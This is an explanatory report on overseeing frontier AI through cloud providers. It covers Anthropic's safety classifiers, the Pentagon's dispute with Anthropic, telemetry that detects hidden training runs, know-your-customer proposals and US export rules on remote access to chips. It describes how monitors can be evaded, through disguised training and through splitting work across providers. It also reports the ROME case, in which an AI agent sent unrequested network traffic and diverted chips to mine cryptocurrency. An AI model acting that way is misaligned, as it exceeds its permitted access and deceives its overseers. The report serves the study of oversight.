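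Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two kinds of screening that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models called classifiers check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content, initially only content related to biological weapons. Offline monitoring uses automated systems to examine conversations afterwards. It can be more accurate because it has more time, but the user has already received the answer by then.

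Anthropic said that its real-time classifiers were consistent across third-party environments. A classifier can run alongside the model on the provider's machines without anyone at Anthropic seeing the conversation. Anthropic said that offline monitoring also covered every environment, but "with some technical implementation differences" and subject to privacy and data retention limits.

Those limits matter because offline monitoring needs a stored record. If a customer opts out of data retention, a classifier can still block a dangerous answer, but reviewers may have nothing to examine later. Anthropic judged that most of the ways a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction involve long processes and repeated conversations. A reviewer with several weeks of records could recognise such a project even if the classifier had let each question through as harmless.

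A user could also spread the work over several platforms, asking some questions through Bedrock, others through Vertex AI and the rest through Foundry. Each provider would see only part of the activity, and Anthropic would see all of it only if every provider shared its records or ran monitoring on Anthropic's behalf. The platform's terms and the customer's settings therefore affect how much a developer can find out, even when the developer uses the same filters everywhere.

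Anthropic also exempts some customers from certain filters if they need this for their work, such as legitimate research on dangerous subjects. It first checks that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, and it can turn the filters back on if it suspects misuse. Anthropic says these access rules are the same in every environment. But a customer that buys Claude through Amazon has its account and billing history with Amazon, so Anthropic may need Amazon's help to check the customer's record.

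Anthropic aimed to retrain its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new way around them, but a new classifier protects a platform's customers only once it is running on that platform. Anthropic's description dates from May 2025 and gives the developer's side of the arrangement. It doesn't specify which employees at Amazon or Google may read a flagged conversation, or when they have to tell Anthropic about one.

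### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government customer may object to the developer having any influence over the model. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in effect treating its products as a possible danger to military systems. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

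The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority agreed, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic contests the designation and asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.

A developer's influence over a model depends on where the model runs. If the government uses it through the developer's own service, the developer can change it or switch it off. If a copy runs on machines that the government or its cloud provider controls, with no outside connection, the developer needs someone else to install an update, and the operator of the machines controls whether the model is switched off. But in both cases the developer has already shaped the model through training, including which requests it refuses, and will shape the next version. The government's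 concern is therefore harder to dismiss for training and future versions than for a sudden shutdown of an isolated copy. A company that couldn't easily enforce limits after delivery would be expected to ask for assurances, as Anthropic did, but the request doesn't prove that Anthropic was in that position.

In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That finding concerned the government's motive, so it didn't settle whether Anthropic could alter a model in military use. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

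The majority's reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants developers to oversee their models after a sale. A developer that can see how a customer uses its model, or correct a dangerous fault, has some of the influence that the government called a risk. If the developer gives up that influence, the government and its cloud provider have to do the monitoring themselves, but in this dispute Anthropic was worried about the government's own use of the model.

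## What can a provider learn about a workload without reading its contents?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not credit any cloud provider with noticing the break-ins of summer 2026. Yet providers routinely collect information from which they could learn a good deal about what their customers are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, proposes that providers help oversee frontier AI as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

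Providers already secure their buildings, and the records they keep for business reasons could help investigators after an incident. Enforcement is technically simple because a provider can stop any customer's machines. It is harder to verify that customers are who they claim to be and that their workloads match what they have declared. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to routinely read customers' code and data, so a provider would have to infer what a job is without reading either.

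### What the provider already holds

Much of the evidence would come from telemetry, the measurements a provider collects about machines in use. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often already collected such data to improve their services.

| Information | What it can reveal | How easily a customer could disguise it |
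|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, sign-in addresses | Who is renting the machines | Some details are easy to fake |
| Number and type of chips, and the network between them | The largest job the customer could run | Very hard |
| Hours of use | Together with the chips, an upper limit on the amount of computation | Very hard |
| Power draw | How busy the chips are, and whether the pattern resembles training | Possible, but makes the job less efficient |
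| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same job | Possible, but may make the job less efficient |
| Traffic into and out of the data centre | Whether outside machines or users are taking part | Possible |
| Chip counters, such as how busy the processor and memory are | The type of job and the amount of computation | Possible, but probably makes the job less efficient |

A provider has billing records for every customer, but its access to chip counters depends on the type of service. On virtual machines, the provider may be able to read the counters through its own software, but on bare-metal machines it may get some readings only if the customer's software passes them on.

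Frontier training has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network work at a high and fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange results at regular intervals, and have little contact with the internet. A chatbot service's workload is usually less steady because it depends on how many people are using the service. Questions and answers also constantly cross the data centre's internet connection.

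### Estimating the size of a training run

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A provider can estimate the total from its billing records and one assumption:

**training FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds**

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an NVIDIA H100. Chips rarely sustain their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40 percent of it, the workload uses 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

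Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer has extra duties. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The customer in the example is just over the European threshold and far below the American one. But the comparison with the European threshold depends on the assumed 40 percent:

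| Share of peak achieved | Estimated total (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 22% below |
| 38.6% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | At the threshold |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 4% above |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 30% above |
| 100% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | More than double |

An error of two percentage points could therefore lead the provider to misjudge whether the customer had crossed the European threshold. No error in the assumed share could put the total above 10²⁶, because even at full speed these chips would need about 116 days to do that much computation. The method can rule out very large runs, but it is unreliable when a run is close to a threshold.

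Peak speed can also be uncertain, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) lists peaks for NVIDIA's older A100 chip from 19.5 trillion FLOP per second in a precise format to 312 trillion in a more compact one. A provider knows which chip it rented out but may not know which format the customer used. Large training runs normally use compact formats, so a sixteen-fold error is unlikely, but a wrong guess between two compact formats could double or halve the estimate.

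Measurements can replace some of these assumptions. The provider could read counters that record how many operations a chip performs, or infer the amount of computation from memory traffic, network traffic and power draw. Power is a rough guide because it isn't proportional to computation. The power readings also have errors. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5 percent for two old generations of chip, and no accuracy figure for the counter that totals the A100's energy use.

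Even a perfect measurement of a customer's total computation gives only an upper limit on how much any one training run used. The customer in the example might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or spent the month answering users' questions. To find out which, the provider has to sort the computation into jobs and identify what each job was.

The estimate would still be useful because regulators have so little other evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical check. A provider's records could reveal that a developer had failed to report a huge run or had understated it tenfold, but they could not settle whether a run took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

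### Telling training from other work

Training and inference use chips differently. During inference, a model passes text through its layers once for each token it writes. In training, the model also works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. When several chips share the job, they also exchange results. These steps repeat throughout the run and leave a regular pattern in power use, memory use and network traffic.

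Early attempts to recognise such patterns were encouraging. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, was 95 percent accurate at identifying which of ten types of model an AI job used. But in most of this research, the experimenters ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

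Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report the most thorough test so far in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised what the machine was doing.

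Once a second, they recorded nine readings that NVIDIA's standard monitoring software provides without slowing the job, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. They trained a classifier to decide whether each 30-second stretch of data came from training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of everything else. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight of the chip models and tested on the ninth, it was over 99 percent accurate on undisguised jobs.

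Disguised jobs were harder to classify. Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it only on the others. Its average accuracy was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent when they included disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It caught between 43 and 87 percent of the jobs that used those disguises. The average is good, but a customer with a strong reason to hide a training run would look for the most effective disguise.

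A false-alarm rate of 3 percent is also a problem when hidden training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs once each, and ten of them are hidden training runs. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 300 other jobs, so only about one alarm in 30 would be genuine. The provider could raise that share by checking each job repeatedly, requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or checking only customers with thousands of chips.

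Heim and colleagues suggest a process that would reduce the number of innocent customers under suspicion. The provider first works out which of its clusters are big enough to train a frontier model and records how known jobs behave on them. It then verifies the identity of any customer who wants to use those clusters and asks what they plan to run. If the classifier's result is inconclusive or doesn't match the customer's answer, the provider investigates. Training would not be suspicious in itself, since many of these customers rent the chips for that purpose.

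It is uncertain how well Rahman and Tajdari's results would apply to a frontier developer. Their experiments used at most eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They argue that larger jobs should be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more. Their results support this, since the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that was spread over several chips. But they tested only NVIDIA hardware, and much of Claude runs on chips that Amazon and Google designed. They also didn't test inference for many users at once, which is the kind a provider would see most often.

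### Can the overseer trust the readings?

All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. This is reasonable when a provider checks a customer on virtual machines, because the customer controls only its own software and the provider takes the readings. The assumption is weaker when a regulator checks a company that runs its own data centre, as Google does. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that such a company could send the regulator invented readings, or old ones from a permitted job.

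Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured power from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. After they added a special rule for the disguise that was hardest to detect, the improved classifier caught at least 98 percent. That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on a new disguise, because they wrote the rule after seeing which disguise had evaded the classifier. However, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which for a frontier run would mean renting many more chips or waiting much longer.

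In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what an inspector could learn from one meter on a large data centre's power supply, since a probe on every chip would be impractical. Large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall. Their program tracks this rhythm even when its pace changes. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

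Disguises could hide a run from most five-minute checks, but hiding it from a full day of checks was harder. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they found, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training, models also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to learn equally well with that disguise.

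This would be a strong check on companies that own their data centres, but all the power data came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues chose some of the features of simulated inference themselves, and a real building has other equipment that could add to or hide the pattern. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it. A trial on a real data centre with a known schedule of jobs would provide much stronger evidence.

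Chip makers could also build secure counters into their chips. NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and people can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores tests of a chip's timing and memory behaviour that could indicate whether the chip is busy, even if an overseer trusts neither the chip nor the machine it is in.

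### What the measurements leave out

A provider can't tell from telemetry what a model is for or whether it is dangerous. A model for designing medicines and a model for writing software could come from training runs of the same size, and the provider's records of the two might look much the same. The records don't show what safeguards the developer added, whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities, or what those tests found. The 2023 US order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but a provider couldn't have checked compliance from power draw or network traffic.

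Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider couldn't verify details like these without access to the customer's code or data. Attestation could prove some of them, but only if the developer cooperates. Even if a developer seals its whole workload, the provider knows how many chips the developer rented, for how long, and roughly how much power they used.

Telemetry can also reveal more than an overseer needs. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it never touches the model's weights or training data. But *Energon* (2025) reports that well-known AI models each had a distinct power pattern on a data-centre chip, which depended on features such as the number of layers. Detailed readings could therefore reveal something about a model's design. Even coarse readings would show when a developer began a large run and how long it lasted.

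That is a particular concern when the provider also competes with the customer. A monitoring scheme could limit the risk by having the provider keep only the estimated size and type of each job and delete the detailed readings, but an investigator would then have less to examine if the classifier made a mistake.

### Jobs spread across several providers

Each provider has records only for its own machines, so if a customer splits its work among several providers, none of them can calculate the total, and each might see only a modest amount of computation. Banks have a similar problem with customers who break up a large payment to avoid a reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

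Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers could not practically stay below a well-chosen threshold by splitting training across providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training computation as the last. If the threshold were just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies had enough chips to take part. The argument is convincing for a model far above the threshold but much weaker for one only slightly above it. It is also weaker now because there are more large providers than in 2024.

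Anthropic spreads its work across several providers for ordinary business reasons, so using several is not suspicious in itself. Even so, Anthropic's total compute use would be hard to calculate from any single provider's records.

Providers could combine their records, but that would mean sharing sensitive customer information with competitors, which might break competition law. They would also need reliable identity checks to establish which accounts belong to the same customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that each provider estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as the running total. The provider would then notice a customer computing fast enough to pass the threshold within a few months, even if the customer moved elsewhere before reaching it.

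### The growing weight of inference

The total computation used in training is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Many recent models give better answers when they reason for longer or make several attempts, so a developer can make up for some lack of training by using more computation at inference. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

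*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU and US legal training-compute thresholds with the UK's voluntary approach and found that none of them places any obligation on inference. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more compute at inference. The smaller training run would be well below both thresholds, and a provider that measured it perfectly could still underestimate what the finished system can do.

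Inference also makes it harder to interpret a customer's total compute. A popular chatbot could use 10²⁵ FLOP in a month without its developer training anything. Modern training also includes a lot of inference, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. The ordinary training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list do not include reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how well a classifier would recognise a run that spends much of its time generating answers.

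In principle, a provider could also watch for unusual amounts of inference. A customer searching software for weaknesses to exploit might use far more computation than one running a customer-service chatbot. But Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubt that such misuse is unusual enough for a provider to notice, or that it will remain so. A security company looking for flaws to fix could have the same pattern of use. The researchers see more promise in combining signals, so that a sudden rise in computation prompts closer inspection only if an automated filter has also detected dangerous content. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is feasible.

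### A firewall alert during the training of ROME

In at least one public case, a provider's monitoring exposed what an AI model was doing. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training ROME, a model designed to carry out long tasks with software tools, on machines rented from Alibaba Cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team first learned of a problem from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which checks network traffic, and not from its own training measurements.

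A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. The team initially suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its own logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the model was using tools and running code. Nobody had asked the model to generate this traffic, and its tasks didn't require it. The model had also diverted some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

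The team then built training examples to teach the model safer behaviour. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

The provider and the developer each had information the other lacked. Alibaba Cloud's firewall could detect forbidden traffic without access to the model or its training data, but the team needed its own logs to establish that a model was responsible. The alerts came from ordinary network security rather than a classifier that reads chip counters. Such a classifier might have helped detect the chips diverted to cryptocurrency mining, since Rahman and Tajdari included mining among the jobs theirs had to distinguish from training.

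The account comes from the team itself, which doesn't say how long the activity went on before the first alert. Alibaba also owns the cloud business, so the team had fewer commercial reasons to be wary of the provider than Anthropic would have with Google or Microsoft.

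## What would know-your-customer rules for computing power require, and what is law?

A provider can estimate the size of a customer's training run from its own records, but those records don't show who ultimately controls the customer or how it plans to use the model. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would help provide that information. They require a business to find out who a customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it plans to do. Banks have worked under such rules for decades.

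*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for applying know-your-customer rules to AI chips. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Heim later led the work on *Governing Through the Cloud*.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

The scheme would apply to any company that rents out enough AI chips to train a frontier model, which in practice means the large cloud providers and a few specialists. Egan and Heim wanted the option to extend it to companies that sell the hardware and to developers that train on their own machines, as Google does. They thought this would probably require a new executive order.

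A customer would come under the scheme once its total computation passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, so that only a handful of models would qualify. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry. It might lower the threshold as developers learned to achieve the same abilities with less computation, or raise it as society became better able to cope with powerful models.

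Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can keep a running total of each customer's computation. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers use far more computation than anyone else. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider advance notice. The running total can overstate the size of the final training run, because developers run many experiments along the way and may rent two to four times as much computation as that run needs.

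The customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also give the full names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key staff and every beneficial owner. The US Treasury defines a beneficial owner as a person who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to.

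Egan and Heim also saw identity checks as an obstacle to an AI system that tried to rent machines for itself, for example to run copies of its own weights. The system would have to pass as a legitimate company.

The provider would keep watching after the customer signed. It would look for orders that outgrew the stated project, and for signs of training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. It would report customers that matched high-risk profiles drawn up by the government. Egan and Heim gave these examples of what a profile might include:

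- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions
- owners, directors or board members with strong links to a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need

Egan and Heim left other laws to determine which customers a provider must refuse, so a report would not automatically lead to a refusal. They recommended that companies on the Entity List need a licence to rent computing power above the threshold. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. Providers would keep records of the customers they accepted and refused. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and penalise providers that ignored it.

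### What similar rules cost and catch in banking

US banks must identify their customers and the customers' owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Identity checks account for only part of those totals.

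The benefits of this spending are much less clear. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The rules may do more good than that figure suggests, because it doesn't count any crime they deter. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that KYC checks on computing power would catch most people who try to evade them.

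Enforcement made a large difference in banking. For more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act took effect, regulators hardly enforced its reporting rules and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting by banks rose sharply. Some customers also began splitting up their transactions to stay under the reporting limit of $10,000 a day, a practice called structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime.

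Shell companies, which exist mainly to hide their owners, are another weakness. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to take effect in January 2024, which would require companies to report their owners to the Treasury, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so its register would give a cloud provider little help in finding out who is behind an American company.

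A scheme for computing power should be easier to run than banking's in one respect. Banks look for suspicious payments among enormous numbers of ordinary ones, while a provider would examine a few customers that each spend tens of millions of dollars. Egan and Heim suggested that a government team could investigate or spot-check companies itself, which it could not do for every bank account. But banking has specialist police and an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, that sets common standards and names countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim proposed an equivalent for computing power, but governments had nothing similar to build on.

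### Moving abroad, splitting orders and other objections

Strict rules in one country could drive customers to providers in another. This was one reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but the United States can't control a chip once it has been shipped to China. They argued that the United States would therefore keep more influence over Chinese companies that rented American chips than over those that turned to other suppliers.

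Egan and Heim also expected American rules to have influence well beyond the United States. US technology companies owned most of the world's larger data centres, and the US government could withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate. That threat is weaker against a foreign provider that already has its chips. Egan and Heim also accepted that the United States couldn't shape the market alone for long.

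A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its orders, as bank customers do with payments. Providers probably already look for one customer posing as several, but to find a customer that has split its work among providers, they would have to compare customer lists. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. They also wanted official guidance on how to share such information without breaking competition law. The technique would work well against a customer that used the same name everywhere, but not against one with several front companies, unless the providers had first traced who owned those companies.

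On privacy, Egan and Heim replied that a provider would need only contracts, billing records and general patterns of use, and wouldn't have to read a customer's code or data. This is a good answer to fears about trade secrets, but it is less reassuring for the directors and owners whose home addresses and ID numbers would go to a cloud company, perhaps one that competes with theirs. Not reading code or data also limits what the provider can confirm. Egan and Heim acknowledged that customers' statements about their plans are hard to verify, especially when customers use confidential computing.

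Small AI firms would be largely exempt at first. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a company with that much to spend can afford to comply. But keeping small firms exempt would require regular reviews of the threshold. When Egan and Heim wrote, the computation used in leading training runs was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate it would grow between 8-fold and 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would cover many more developers.

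Small cloud providers would find KYC rules harder to comply with. They would need compliance staff as soon as they had a cluster large enough for the rules to apply, and would have fewer customers to spread the cost over than Microsoft, which was already calling for such rules. Egan and Heim wanted the government to bring in outside researchers to keep the industry from gaining too much influence over its regulator.

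### Shutting out rivals and overseeing everyone

The proposal has two aims, which call for different rules. One is to stop foreign rivals, especially China's armed forces, from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The other is to warn the government about dangerous AI development by anyone, including American companies.

To shut out rivals, a provider mainly needs to know who owns the customer. It can refuse a Chinese military laboratory without knowing what the laboratory is training, and it has no reason to question an American developer. A safety regulator, however, already knows who OpenAI and Anthropic are. It needs to know when they start a training run that could produce dangerous abilities, how they protect the weights and what their tests have found, none of which identity checks reveal.

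The right threshold may also depend on the rule's purpose. A rule aimed at rivals might need to cover small customers, because a rival could do damage by using a modest cluster to run a model that someone else had trained. Oversight of frontier development can focus on the largest training runs.

Egan and Heim linked the aims by proposing that providers confirm, before granting access, that a customer followed any safety practices the law required. In 2023, US developers had made only voluntary promises, so providers would have had nothing to confirm until Congress or the president made such practices mandatory. Since then, federal rules on providers' customers have focused on foreign customers.

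### American attempts before 2026

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers. Three years later, under President Biden, the department proposed a rule to carry this out. Providers would have had to run identification programmes and ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with malicious hacking.

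The reporting duty came from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis. But the Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final rule, and the proposed rule isn't legally binding.

California came closer to overseeing domestic developers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which mainly concerned models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Anyone operating a large computing cluster would have had duties towards the public whenever a customer used enough computing power to train such a model:

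- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models

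These duties would have applied to both American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. California's SB 53, passed a year later, puts safety duties on developers but omits the duties for cluster operators.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made the next federal attempt in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, limited where companies could send advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and relied on national quotas of computing power, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

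As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained, the Diffusion Rule also warned cloud providers in the United States about helping a foreign company's US subsidiary train an advanced model and then handing over the weights. BIS saw a substantial risk that such weights would end up abroad. The warning depended on where the customer or its parent was headquartered, so it would not have applied to an American developer training an identical model.

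BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. The withdrawal also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) withdrew the Diffusion Rule and brought some rented computing power under export control. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

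A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargoed countries, known in export law as Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules.

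The location of the customer's staff therefore doesn't matter. If a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company rents chips in Norway, the rule treats it as Chinese. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent rents the same chips, this part of the rule doesn't apply, even if its engineers work in Beijing.

If a data centre receives its chips for one purpose and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator may need a licence for the change, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original export. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

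The KYC element comes from the duty to investigate. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. In US export law, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids asking can still be held to know. Suppliers therefore have to ask data centres about their customers, and data centres have to ask those customers who owns them.

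The rule doesn't ban these sales, because BIS reviews applications case by case. In January 2026, BIS had put some exports of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China itself under the same kind of review. The conditions for those exports include a volume limit, outside testing and strict KYC requirements, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

Data centres already serving the listed companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, which matters to operators that signed Chinese customers when US export rules did not forbid it.

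Commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a social media company could use the same chips to recommend videos one month and train a chatbot the next, so the data centre has to know what kind of work the customer is doing as well as who owns the customer. Telemetry could help, but most published classifiers try to distinguish training from other work, and recommender systems need training too.

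The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS fears that chips sent to these countries will end up in China. Exports to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

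### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

**989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP**

Perkins Coie's figures for the Diffusion Rule give the same result. A national quota of 790,000,000 TPP was equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 each. The new threshold is therefore:

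**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. A customer using the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP per chip, would reach the threshold with about 330 chips.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold for remote access | 12,000,000 | 760 |
| Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
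| Diffusion Rule's basic national quota | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Smallest cluster covered by SB 1047 | 1,600,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last row is a conversion, because SB 1047 set its limit at 10²⁰ operations per second and did not use TPP.

These numbers are small for frontier AI. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic took over from SpaceX in May, has nearly 300 times as many chips as the 760 that would reach the new threshold. TPP also measures how powerful the chips are, not how long the customer uses them. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

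The November threshold would therefore be a poor way to identify frontier training runs, but BIS has the broader aim of limiting both the training and the running of advanced models for military and intelligence work. A cluster of several hundred chips is too slow to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time, but it can adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

### An opinion from 2009

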